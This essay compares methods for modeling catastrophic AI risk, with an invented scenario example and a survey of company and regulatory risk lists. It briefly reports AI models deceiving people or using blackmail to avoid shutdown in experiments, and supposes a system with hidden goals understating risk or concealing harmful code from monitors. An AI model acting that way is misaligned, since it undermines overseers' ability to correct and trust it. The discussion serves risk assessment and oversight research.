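Few people know enough about both AI and a particular danger, such as attacks on power grids, to estimate the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore explores using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. For a cyber attack, an estimator might give the probability that an attacker succeeds at one stage, which can sometimes be checked against records of real attacks.

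A model's agreement with people is much harder to interpret when the subject is extinction. A model estimate of 3 per cent would match the tournament's experts but differ from its superforecasters by a factor of eight, so evaluators have to choose which group to use as the standard. The surveys may also have been in the model's training data. An estimate of 5 per cent could simply reproduce the AI Impacts median, and its agreement with the researchers would then add no evidence. A fairer test would use questions for which people's answers were still unpublished.

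Simulated panels can also hide how much experts disagree. When one model answers a hundred times, each time in the role of a different specialist, every answer still comes from the same training. If the answers cluster tightly around one number, the result looks precise only because it leaves out the disagreement between experts, which made up half of the variation in the human panel.

Asking AI about the danger from AI is also circular. Developers train their models in how to discuss the subject, so an estimate may reflect a company's choices about tone. A system with hidden goals would have a reason to give a low figure, and the people trying to detect such systems would be relying on that figure. This is a smaller problem when AI estimates the success rate of a phishing email than when it estimates the probability that humans lose control.

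Language models are better suited to testing the questions. A researcher could ask one model the same question thousands of times, varying whether it uses percentages or odds and whether it gives examples of common or rare events, with a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The results would describe the model and not people, but they could show which wordings are worth trying on a human panel, whose members have limited time and remember their earlier answers.

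## The same AI assumptions put through four methods

No team in the cases so far put one set of beliefs about advanced AI through all four families of method. An invented example can do this because its writer can fix the beliefs in advance. All the figures in the example below are made up.

It has three factors with two states each. AI progress is fast or gradual. Rivalry between the leading developers and their governments is intense or limited. Oversight is weak or strong, where strong means that regulators can test a system before release and stop it. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible futures.

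A government planner wants to know which AI dangers to prepare for and starts from three assumptions. Intense rivalry makes developers hurry and resist rules. Fast progress raises the stakes of the race and leaves regulators behind. Weak oversight lets companies move faster and compete harder.

### Four stories

With intuitive logics, the planner's workshop picks two of the three factors as axes, say progress and oversight, which gives four stories. If progress is fast and oversight is weak, companies release powerful systems that no outsider has tested. If progress is gradual and oversight is weak, people hand over one task after another to systems that nobody checks, and small failures pile up. If progress is fast and oversight is strong, inspectors have real powers but struggle to keep up. The story with gradual progress and strong oversight is the calmest of the four.

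The method gives no reason to spend more time on one story than on another, although some teams add probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* has three projections (a plateau, a continued pace and an accelerated pace) and gives the accelerated one a 45 per cent chance of happening within 36 months.

Rivalry becomes a background assumption, so one writer may assume an arms race and another a truce, and the matrix won't show their disagreement. If the group had chosen progress and rivalry as its axes, oversight would have become the background assumption instead, and all four writers could have taken competent regulators for granted.

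### Eight combinations, or six

General morphological analysis (GMA) keeps all three factors. The planner checks 12 pairs of states, and if none is impossible, all eight futures remain.

Suppose someone argues that intense rivalry rules out strong oversight, because no government would hold back its own companies in a race. If the group agrees, it strikes out that pair, which leaves six futures. Oversight is weak in every one that has intense rivalry. A reader who sees only the final table could mistake this for a finding, although the group assumed it. The assumption is also doubtful, since rival governments might each regulate their own companies strictly to keep powerful systems under state control.

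An analyst may rule out a pair of conditions only because of how one of them is defined. The survey form for *AI Alternative Futures*, the project behind the table with 15 million combinations, defines weak international governance as a "decline of collective action due to competition or conflict". Under that definition, weak governance would nearly contradict limited rivalry, and a careful analyst might rule out the pair. Yet governance can also be weak when nobody is racing, because governments see no urgency.

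A planner can't write eight full plans, so someone usually has to choose among the remaining futures. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis and expert consultation to produce five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations. According to the Centre's *The future of AI*, the team chose them for diversity as well as plausibility. In the invented example, someone choosing for diversity would probably pick two futures that differ in all three factors, such as "fast, intense, weak" and "gradual, limited, strong". Cross-impact balances would happen to leave the same two.

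### Two worlds that sustain themselves

For cross-impact balances (CIB), the planner turns the beliefs into scores. Opposite states have opposite effects, so the planner scores the effect of limited rivalry as -2 on fast progress and +2 on gradual progress.

| Influence of | on fast progress | on intense rivalry | on weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | | +2 |
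| Weak oversight | +1 | +1 | |

The fast, intense, weak future is consistent because each of its states has a total of +3 and the opposite state has -3. The same is true of the gradual, limited, strong future. The other six futures are inconsistent.

Gradual progress with weak oversight is therefore ruled out, whether rivalry is intense or limited. If rivalry is intense, gradual progress scores -3 (-2 from rivalry and -1 from weak oversight), while fast progress scores +3. If rivalry is limited, weak oversight scores -3 (-1 from gradual progress and -2 from limited rivalry), while strong oversight scores +3. The shortfall is 6 in both cases and in the other four failures, so a more lenient cut-off would leave the planner with either the same two futures or all eight.

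A CIB analyst could reply that the missing futures are temporary. If the analyst corrects the worst-supported factor first, gradual progress with intense rivalry and weak oversight turns into the fast race. If rivalry is limited instead, oversight recovers and the result is the calm world. But such a transition could last for years, as with the climate scenarios.

The path also depends on how the analyst makes the corrections. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* notes that repeated updating ends in either a fixed scenario or a small cycle. If the analyst corrects all three factors at once, four of the eight futures in the example never settle and end up alternating between a fast, limited, weak scenario and a gradual, intense, strong one. Nobody would expect the world to alternate like this, so the cycle comes from the updating rule.

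### Probabilities

For the probabilistic model, the planner starts with a 60 per cent chance of intense rivalry. The chance of fast progress is 50 per cent if rivalry is intense and 20 per cent if it is limited. The chance of weak oversight depends on both:

| | Fast progress | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 70% | 50% |
| Limited rivalry | 40% | 20% |

The probability of the fast, intense, weak future is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. The planner puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent with fast progress and weak oversight, 10 per cent with gradual progress and weak oversight, and 2 per cent whenever oversight is strong. Multiplying each future's probability by its chance of catastrophe gives its contribution to the total risk, in percentage points.

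| Progress, rivalry, oversight | In the GMA six? | Consistent in CIB? | Probability | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, intense, weak | Yes | Yes | 21.0% | 4.20 |
| Fast, intense, strong | No | No | 9.0% | 0.18 |
| Fast, limited, weak | Yes | No | 3.2% | 0.64 |
| Fast, limited, strong | Yes | No | 4.8% | 0.10 |
| Gradual, intense, weak | Yes | No | 15.0% | 1.50 |
| Gradual, intense, strong | No | No | 15.0% | 0.30 |
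| Gradual, limited, weak | Yes | No | 6.4% | 0.64 |
| Gradual, limited, strong | Yes | Yes | 25.6% | 0.51 |
| Total | | | 100% | 8.07 |

The total risk is about 8.1 per cent. CIB correctly keeps the two most probable futures, but together they have a probability of only 0.466. A planner who models only those two counts 4.7 of the 8.1 percentage points, so the estimate is too low. If the planner then treats the two as the whole range of futures, the estimate becomes 4.7 / 0.466, or 10.1 per cent, which is too high.

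Most of the missing risk is in the two futures with gradual progress and weak oversight, which contribute 2.1 points, over a quarter of the total.

The GMA group struck out the pairing of intense rivalry with strong oversight, which has a probability of 0.24, but removing it lowers the risk estimate by only 0.5 points. The survey form's definition would remove limited rivalry with weak oversight, which has a probability of only 0.096, yet removing that pair lowers the estimate by 1.3 points. A group deciding whether to strike out a pair should therefore consider how bad those futures would be as well as how likely they are.

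The four stories are far from equally likely. The calm one has a probability of 40.6 per cent, and the one with fast progress and strong oversight has a probability of 13.8 per cent. The level of rivalry also shouldn't be left to each writer's taste. Rivalry is intense in 87 per cent of the cases with fast progress and weak oversight, so a version of that story set during a truce would be unusual.

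### What the planner would guard against

| Method | What stands out | Likely priority | Easily overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics | Weak oversight causes trouble at either speed | Rules that work in all four stories | Rivalry |
| GMA with eight futures | Every mixture is possible | A check of each plan against all eight | Which futures matter most |
| GMA with six futures | Intense rivalry always comes with weak oversight | Reducing rivalry before building oversight | Rivals who regulate strictly |
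| CIB | A race and a calm world each sustain themselves | Limiting rivalry or slowing progress | Gradual progress with weak oversight |
| Probabilities | Weak oversight accounts for 87 per cent of the risk | Strengthening oversight | Whether strong oversight would last |

CIB and the probabilistic model differ most on oversight. Suppose the planner could permanently fix one factor and leave the other two free. In the CIB table, fixing rivalry at limited or progress at gradual leaves only the calm world, and strong oversight follows without further effort. Fixing oversight at strong leaves two consistent futures, in one of which the race continues. If the planner introduces strong oversight during a race but doesn't hold it in place, the scores favour a return to weak oversight.

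In the probabilistic model, guaranteeing strong oversight cuts the risk by 6.1 percentage points, to 2 per cent. Guaranteeing limited rivalry cuts it by 3.3 points, and guaranteeing gradual progress cuts it by 3.0. These figures depend on the assumption that the planner's probabilities describe causes, so that forcing a change in rivalry would affect progress and oversight as the table indicates.

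A planner could accept both answers. The probabilistic model estimates how much good strong oversight would do if it lasted, and CIB indicates that a race would put constant pressure on that oversight. Together, the results support making oversight hard to repeal and putting some effort into reducing rivalry. A planner who used only the probabilistic model might pass a good law without anticipating that the next government would drop it to keep up with a competitor. Relying only on CIB might lead the planner to put everything into diplomacy and neglect the regulators, assuming that strong oversight would come by itself.

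The CIB planner also misses a slow danger. If progress is gradual and oversight is weak, people could come to depend on AI systems in courts, banks and ministries before anyone has the power to check them. The narrative method does better than CIB here because its choice of axes requires someone to write that scenario.

The choice matters more when many people use the same set of scenarios. GO-Science hopes that its 2026 scenarios will be a shared baseline for thinking about AI across the British government. If a planner's two CIB futures were that baseline, every department would prepare for a race or for calm, and none would have a reason to prepare for slow neglect.

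### Changing one assumption

Fast progress may weaken oversight because regulators fall behind, but a run of startling advances could also frighten governments into acting. Suppose the planner now assumes that fast progress promotes strong oversight, to the same degree that they had assumed it weakens oversight.

In the CIB table, the score of +1 for weak oversight becomes -1. The same two futures survive, because rivalry still has more influence on oversight than progress does. In the probabilistic model, the planner swaps the two columns of the oversight table. With intense rivalry, the chance of weak oversight becomes 50 per cent if progress is fast and 70 per cent if it is gradual. With limited rivalry, it becomes 20 per cent if progress is fast and 40 per cent if it is gradual. The total risk falls only slightly, from 8.1 to 7.7 per cent.

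The contents of that total change much more. Gradual progress with weak oversight now contributes 3.4 points, slightly more than fast progress with weak oversight, which contributes 3.3. The two CIB survivors hold only 34 per cent of the probability and less than half of the risk. Slowing progress also looks much less useful:

| What the planner guarantees | Cut in risk, original belief | Cut in risk, changed belief |
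|---|---|---|
| Strong oversight | 6.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Limited rivalry | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Gradual progress | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |

Under both beliefs, strong oversight ranks first and weak oversight accounts for about 87 per cent of the risk. This result holds under both only because the planner assumed from the start that strong oversight reduces the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent at any speed. The case for slowing AI is less robust because it depends heavily on what fast progress does to regulators.

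The CIB result changes if fast progress is scored as promoting strong oversight more strongly. At a score of 2 instead of 1, the influence of progress exactly balances that of rivalry. Ties count as consistent, so four futures survive: fast progress with intense rivalry and gradual progress with limited rivalry, each with either weak or strong oversight. At 3, the highest score on the scale, two futures survive: fast progress with intense rivalry and strong oversight, and gradual progress with limited rivalry and weak oversight. The first table excluded both.

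Neither the list of four stories nor the list of eight combinations changes, because neither used the belief. Their stability is therefore not a sign of accuracy. Writers in a workshop would notice the change in the belief only when they had to explain how oversight had become weak or strong.

### The limits of an invented example

This example shows that a method can remove a danger from the results while the beliefs stay the same, but not that this happens often or that the effect is as large in real work. Different figures could have made the methods agree. For instance, if catastrophe were possible only in the fast, intense, weak future, the futures that survive CIB would contain all the risk.

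The claim that all four methods used the same beliefs needs qualifying. The scores and the original probabilities point in the same direction, but there is no fixed way to convert one into the other. A score of +2 might mean that a state becomes 10 percentage points more likely, or 40. The CIB table also includes the influence of oversight on rivalry, while the probabilistic model starts with rivalry and has no separate term for that influence. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies using cross-impact analysis ask experts for probabilities instead of scores on a scale. That would make the comparison more exact, but it would require more precise judgments than the experts may have.

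The small size of the example also exaggerates some effects. Because opposite states have exactly opposite influences, every consistent future has a consistent mirror image. Real experts might think that intense rivalry harms oversight more than limited rivalry helps it. Adding a middle state for each factor could also make a moderate future consistent, as many were in the larger climate study.

People can also agree more easily when there are only three pairs of factors to discuss. In a discussion of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, one participant doubted that experts would agree on enough of the relationships between factors, and pointed out that the 14 factors used by Kilian and colleagues form 91 pairs. With that many pairs, disagreements between people could easily matter more than the choice of method. The example here has only one invented planner, so it doesn't show the effect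 of such disagreements.

The example also can't show which method gives the most accurate picture, and there is little real evidence on this. Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies of its accuracy. They also warn that the simulations used in many versions of the method concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes.

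### A published CIB study of AI

Published CIB studies of AI futures are scarce, and there seems to be none on AI catastrophe. The nearest is about technology policy in Iran. *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* (Mohebbi and Torfi, 2025) used CIB software to develop scenarios up to 2035. Its 12 experts were three academics and nine people from companies and public bodies.

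The final table had six factors: government support, infrastructure, the challenges of a technological "singularity", geopolitics, AI applications in priority industries, and the centres that monitor technology and support start-ups. Five factors had three states and the singularity had two, which gives 3⁵ × 2 = 486 combinations. Mohebbi and Torfi describe four scenarios:

- In "AI Vacuum", government support is weak, skilled people emigrate and the country is isolated.
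- In "AI Renaissance", good policy, foreign investment and advanced infrastructure reinforce one another.
- In "Mirage of AI", progress is patchy and depends on foreign technology.
- In "AI Transactions", growth is more balanced and comes through international partnerships.

The results resemble those of the invented example. The vacuum scenario has no inconsistency and the renaissance scenario has the highest internal consistency, while both mixed scenarios contain states that work against each other. Mohebbi and Torfi kept the mixed scenarios and even present the balanced one as a realistic path for Iran, although a strict consistency test would have excluded it. That seems sensible for a country that is changing its policies.

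They are less careful about likelihood. They call the vacuum the most probable scenario, partly because it had the greatest weight in the software and partly because it fits current conditions in Iran. In CIB, a scenario's weight normally counts how many starting combinations lead to it after repeated correction. In the invented example, correcting the worst factor first leads four of the eight futures to the race and four to the calm world, so the two have equal weights, although the planner's probabilities for them were 21 and 25.6 per cent. The fit with current conditions is a better argument, and can be made without the software.

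They labelled the states of each factor in advance as green (desirable), yellow (static) or red (critical), which may have encouraged the two extremes. An expert who sees those labels may tend to score one green state as promoting another, even when the link is weak. Nobody tested this, but a planner could do so by giving half the experts the same states without the colours.

The study also covers a narrow range of dangers. The bad state of its singularity factor is a general increase in instability and risk, which the vacuum scenario illustrates with privacy breaches. The worst outcome is that Iran falls behind. The researchers dropped other dangers before anyone scored an influence. Their first list of 25 candidate factors included cyber security and the military and medical uses of AI, but neither factor was among the 12 they kept after experts rated the candidates for importance and uncertainty.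 None of the 486 combinations therefore had a state for an AI-assisted cyber attack or for a military system that goes wrong.

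## What companies and regulators track, and why

The Iranian researchers published the list of factors they started with, so readers can see which dangers they dropped. AI companies and governments have also cut a long list of possible dangers to a short one. They usually publish their criteria but seldom the dangers they rejected, so readers have to infer from the short list whether method or evidence produced it.

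### The current lists

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four thresholds, or levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two are helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types. The third concerns misaligned AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth is automating research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI, although Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research.

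OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates tracked categories, which have thresholds that trigger safeguards, from research categories, which OpenAI is still studying. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists three main tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment.

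The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must also look for others. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

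| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | All four kinds | All four kinds | All four kinds |
| Cyber attacks | No threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the AI acts without oversight |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Partly, as research categories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | No |
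| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Chemical and biological weapons and some form of loss of control appear in all five lists. The lists differ most clearly on manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Five months later, Google added manipulation that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The two companies made these opposite changes with access to much the same research.

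### The longer inventories

Researchers who try to list every AI risk end up with far more risks than companies and regulators track. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database first published in 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and sorted them into seven domains, including discrimination, misinformation and socioeconomic harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for safety engineers to use as a checklist. It has sections on financial harm, bias, privacy and the environment as well as weapons and cyber attacks.

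*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is more selective, because it covers only threats to whole societies or economies. It draws 13 categories from 86 documents, selected from an initial 1,781. Three of the categories (control, security and warfare) closely match the tracked dangers, and two (information and power) overlap with them. The five lists give little or no direct coverage to the other eight: democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, and irreversible social change.

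Companies have other ways of dealing with some of the dangers their scaling policies leave out. Anthropic says its scaling policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for others. But a danger outside the scaling policy has no threshold, so no test result will trigger stronger safeguards against it.

An inventory isn't a neutral standard either. Many of the search terms used to compile the 13 categories came from the EU's AI Act, and the search excluded anything not in English. In a trial, one wording of the search found relevant documents 13 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. The researchers recorded what scholars discuss without judging whether it is plausible, so a category's inclusion is not evidence that the danger is serious.

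### The argument from method

Someone who thinks the short list owes more to method than to evidence has to defend four claims:

1. Different methods produce different lists of threats.
2. The people who choose what to track rely on only a few methods.
3. The missing dangers are the ones those methods handle badly.
4. Evidence alone would have led to a different list.

The workshops and the climate recheck give some support to the claim that different methods produce different threats, but other things also varied in both cases. A review of loss-of-control scenarios is a cleaner example. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, searched 130 works and found 40 such scenarios. They then kept only the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. The 12 came from the same 40, so the filter alone accounts for the difference.

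The filter also favoured scenarios whose losses are easy to estimate. Four of the 12 remaining scenarios end in human extinction, where the loss is total. The study excluded human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence, because its effects were too uncertain for the method. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be distorted because extinction is easier to assess. A reader who saw only the final 12 could conclude that researchers worry about extinction and hardly at all about disempowerment.

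The claim that the field relies on a few methods fits how it assesses dangers better than how it chooses which ones to assess. Google sets its thresholds by tracing "the main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities the model would need, then tests for those abilities. Jackson and colleagues sort current practice into three groups: tests of ability, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and scattered quantitative studies. It is less clear how the companies first decided which dangers to assess. Google mentions its internal risk taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research, but gives no procedure that others could repeat.

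Ease of measurement seems to matter at both stages. Touzet and colleagues find that what analysts quantify depends more on which measurements are available than on which risks are most important in their scenarios. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a danger as relevant only if it is measurable, as well as plausible, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Anthropic says it tests AI research before other kinds of research partly because AI research is "more tractable to assess".

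It makes sense for a company that has to decide when to add safeguards to track only dangers it can measure, since a threshold that nobody can test is hard to enforce. But this rule also makes the list of threats depend on the method used to select them. If two dangers were equally likely and equally severe but only one had a test, the rule would leave out the other.

### Gradual threats

Slow dangers are the best test of whether the risks that companies and regulators leave out are the ones that threat-modeling methods tend to miss. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover destroys humanity's prospects, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyber attacks and job losses, weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible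 collapse.

An invented example shows why separate assessments would miss this. Suppose a financial crisis has a 1 per cent chance of causing a collapse in a healthy society, and each of five AI-related disruptions doubles that chance, so that all five together raise it to 32 per cent. An assessor who looked at each disruption on its own would find an increase of one percentage point, and adding the five increases to the original 1 per cent would give only 6 per cent.

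*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over institutions gradually, without a final shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over most of this work, that dependence weakens, and institutions could drift away from what people want while still running smoothly. Each handover makes sense to whoever decides on it because the AI is cheaper or better, and no AI system has to plot against anyone. Changes in one area also make resistance harder in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrict them.

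Current procedures are poorly suited to detecting either danger. SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, so 400 incidents that each caused $5 million in damage would not qualify, even though they would total $2 billion. A company's test measures what one model can do, but gradual disempowerment could come from dozens of ordinary models from different developers. It could also fail OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable, even if it met the other four conditions, because there is no accepted test for how much an institution still depends on people.

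The documents behind the 13 categories suggest that systemic risks from AI tend to build up over time. This means scholars had described such dangers before the companies wrote their latest lists, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap. If method keeps these dangers off the lists, it does so when people choose what to track rather than when they look for possible threats.

There are plausible reasons other than method. Slow harm gives people time to notice and respond, so a company may reasonably focus its limited effort on attacks that leave no second chance. No single company can prevent society from becoming dependent on AI, so governments may be better placed to watch for it. The evidence for gradual catastrophe is also thin. Kasirzadeh's argument requires disruptions to compound faster than people repair the damage, and societies have recovered from many wars, recessions and epidemics.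 Someone using an excellent method could still rank gradual threats below engineered pandemics.

Kasirzadeh reached the accumulative hypothesis through systems analysis, the study of how parts of a system affect one another. Researchers on existential risk seldom use this method, which fits the idea that new methods reveal new threats. But a prior interest in social harm could also have led Kasirzadeh to choose systems analysis.

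Difficulty of measurement explains other omissions less well. Researchers have tested language models for discrimination for years, so it can't be why no company has a catastrophic threshold for discrimination. More likely, companies don't consider discrimination catastrophic. A preference for what is easy to test also can't, alone, explain why companies track some dangers that are very hard to measure. Anthropic still has a threshold for automated research, which it has revised twice since February 2026 and admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

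### Cyber attacks

The evidence is strongest for cyber risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. Within days of the tests, OpenAI was slowing the release as a result, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

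Anthropic had already acted on test results in April, when it restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less certain.

Evidence from real attacks followed in November 2026, when CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The rise supports giving cyber attacks a higher priority, but it is much weaker evidence about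 the chance of a catastrophe, because a large increase in ordinary theft doesn't show that anyone can shut down a power grid.

Anthropic's scaling policy still has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company's August 2026 assessment left cyber attacks out of its core threats, though he accepts that there is an argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic does include offensive cyber operations among the priorities in a policy proposal for governments. New evidence has led the company to treat cyber attacks as a serious danger when it releases models and advises legislators, but its main framework still defines catastrophe in a way that excludes them.

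A list of threats based only on incidents would also have been different. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and outsiders copying its models' abilities. Only biological misuse has its own threshold in the scaling policy. But incidents are evidence about what happens often, and a list of catastrophes is supposed to cover rare and extreme harm, for which nobody has that kind of record.

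Assessments of cyber attacks also respond to evidence because there are good methods for studying the attacks. Tests can use real software, companies keep records of attacks, and analysts share a catalogue of attackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used that catalogue in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* to classify a year of real attacks in which people misused AI. A rise in people's dependence on AI might go unnoticed for years because nobody keeps a comparable record of it.

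### Loss of control

Loss of control joined the list of tracked dangers because of theoretical arguments, before there was much direct evidence. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, already had a threshold for AI systems that could copy themselves and survive without help. Most of the experiments in which models deceived people or used blackmail to avoid a shutdown came later, and they gave people more reason to keep loss of control on the list.

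The evidence is still too weak to show how large the risk is. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR agreed with the new rating as a best guess in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because it trusted the company's safeguards or alignment training.

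METR called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A procedure that would return "low" whether the risk was low or moderate gives people little reason to change their minds, so the rating depends heavily on the judgment they started with.

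Limited ability is also a poor safeguard while AI is improving fast. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident than before about one unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test can't show how much more dangerous the latest model is when every new model gets nearly full marks.

METR had found a similar weakness in May 2026, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. That doesn't mean the risk was high. These reviews are useful evidence about method because METR examined the same models and had access to some unpublished material, so its doubts concern the reasoning more than the facts.

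### Laws, copying and shared views

The companies' lists are older than the laws, so they can't have come from legal definitions. Anthropic published its first policy two years before California passed SB 53. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act also refers to the dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", including weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

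Laws can still keep a list of risks in place once it exists. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the requirements in California and Europe. A company that has built its tests and paperwork around a legal category has little reason to drop that category, and somewhat less time for other risks. But the wording of the law doesn't always narrow the list. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which could cover most of the 13 categories. The Code's drafters chose the four named risks from that much wider definition.

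Some companies clearly copied from others. Anthropic wanted its policy to be "exportable", and Anthropic (2026) describes it as an example from which others might draw inspiration. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the third leading company to adopt a framework, and cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's in its first footnote. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than if they had chosen independently. If the first company's method missed something, the others could easily have missed it too.

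But the companies did not copy everything. They differ on cyber attacks and manipulation, and Anthropic has replaced its original threshold for self-copying systems. Copying also doesn't explain why the first list contained what it did.

The people consulted may matter more than any of this. Kasirzadeh suggests that discussions of decisive risk grew out of a model of AI as an agent acting in an environment, and that prominent writers on the subject often share worldviews such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Researchers who focus on discrimination or surveillance tend to use other models and belong to other communities. If so, the effects of method and panel are hard to separate, because people choose methods that suit the dangers they already worry about. Someone could test this by asking labour economists and constitutional lawyers to follow Google's procedure,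 and AI safety researchers to do a systems analysis. If the economists still listed weapons and cyber attacks first, the procedure would explain much of the ranking.

### Using several models

If every method has gaps, one remedy is to use more than one. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risk. The experts did not agree on which model structure suits which danger. Analysts can choose among fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other structures, and when two groups use different ones for the same attack, their answers are difficult to compare.

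There is also no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. This applies even to cyber attacks, where analysts share a catalogue of techniques. They have no equivalent catalogue for weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control, so it is harder to see what they have left out.

The participants were coming to think that the field needs several models. One reason is that officials ask different questions, and a single model built for both enforcing safety limits and choosing between safeguards could do either job badly.

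The other reason is that disagreement between threat models can be informative. Suppose one team estimates the risk of AI sabotage inside a company by testing whether AI models can hide harmful code, and another by studying how often staff approve an AI system's work without checking it. If the first team finds a low risk and the second a high one, a company that compares the estimates instead of averaging them can see that its safety depends on the AI remaining bad at concealment. It can then spend money on human checks before that changes.

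Averaging is also a problem because models of AI catastrophe have no track record to base the weights on. Weather forecasters can check their models against the weather every day and give more weight to those with a better record. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, but the weights would have to come from judgment. If one model puts the annual risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, equal weights give about 5 per cent, while weights of nine to one in favour of the lower estimate give about 1 per cent. A regulator would learn more from the two original figures and the reason they differ.

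Experiments can check some of the steps in a threat model. For example, researchers can give novice hackers the same challenge with and without an AI system and compare the improvement with what each threat model assumed. This can show that a threat model is wrong about one step, but it can't show that a model includes every step.

Running several models also takes a lot of work, because collecting experts' judgments properly requires time and a trained organiser. The workshop participants thought that analysts should update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. With three models for each of four dangers, or twelve in total, six such releases a year would mean 72 updates. The participants already worried that too few people work on risk models to keep up.

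Even a large collection of threat models can all miss the same danger. Two teams may agree only because they consulted the same experts, used the same tests and started from the same list of dangers. The workshop paper also has this limit, since it covers weapons, cyber attacks and parts of loss of control but not the loss of jobs. Building more models of the dangers it covers would reveal nothing more about gradual disempowerment.

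A better collection would include at least one threat model with a different starting point. For example, a team could start with the institutions people depend on, such as courts, banks and elections, and work back to how each might stop serving them. Given the results of the experiments with car fault trees, the team would also be wise to write its own list of dangers before seeing anyone else's.

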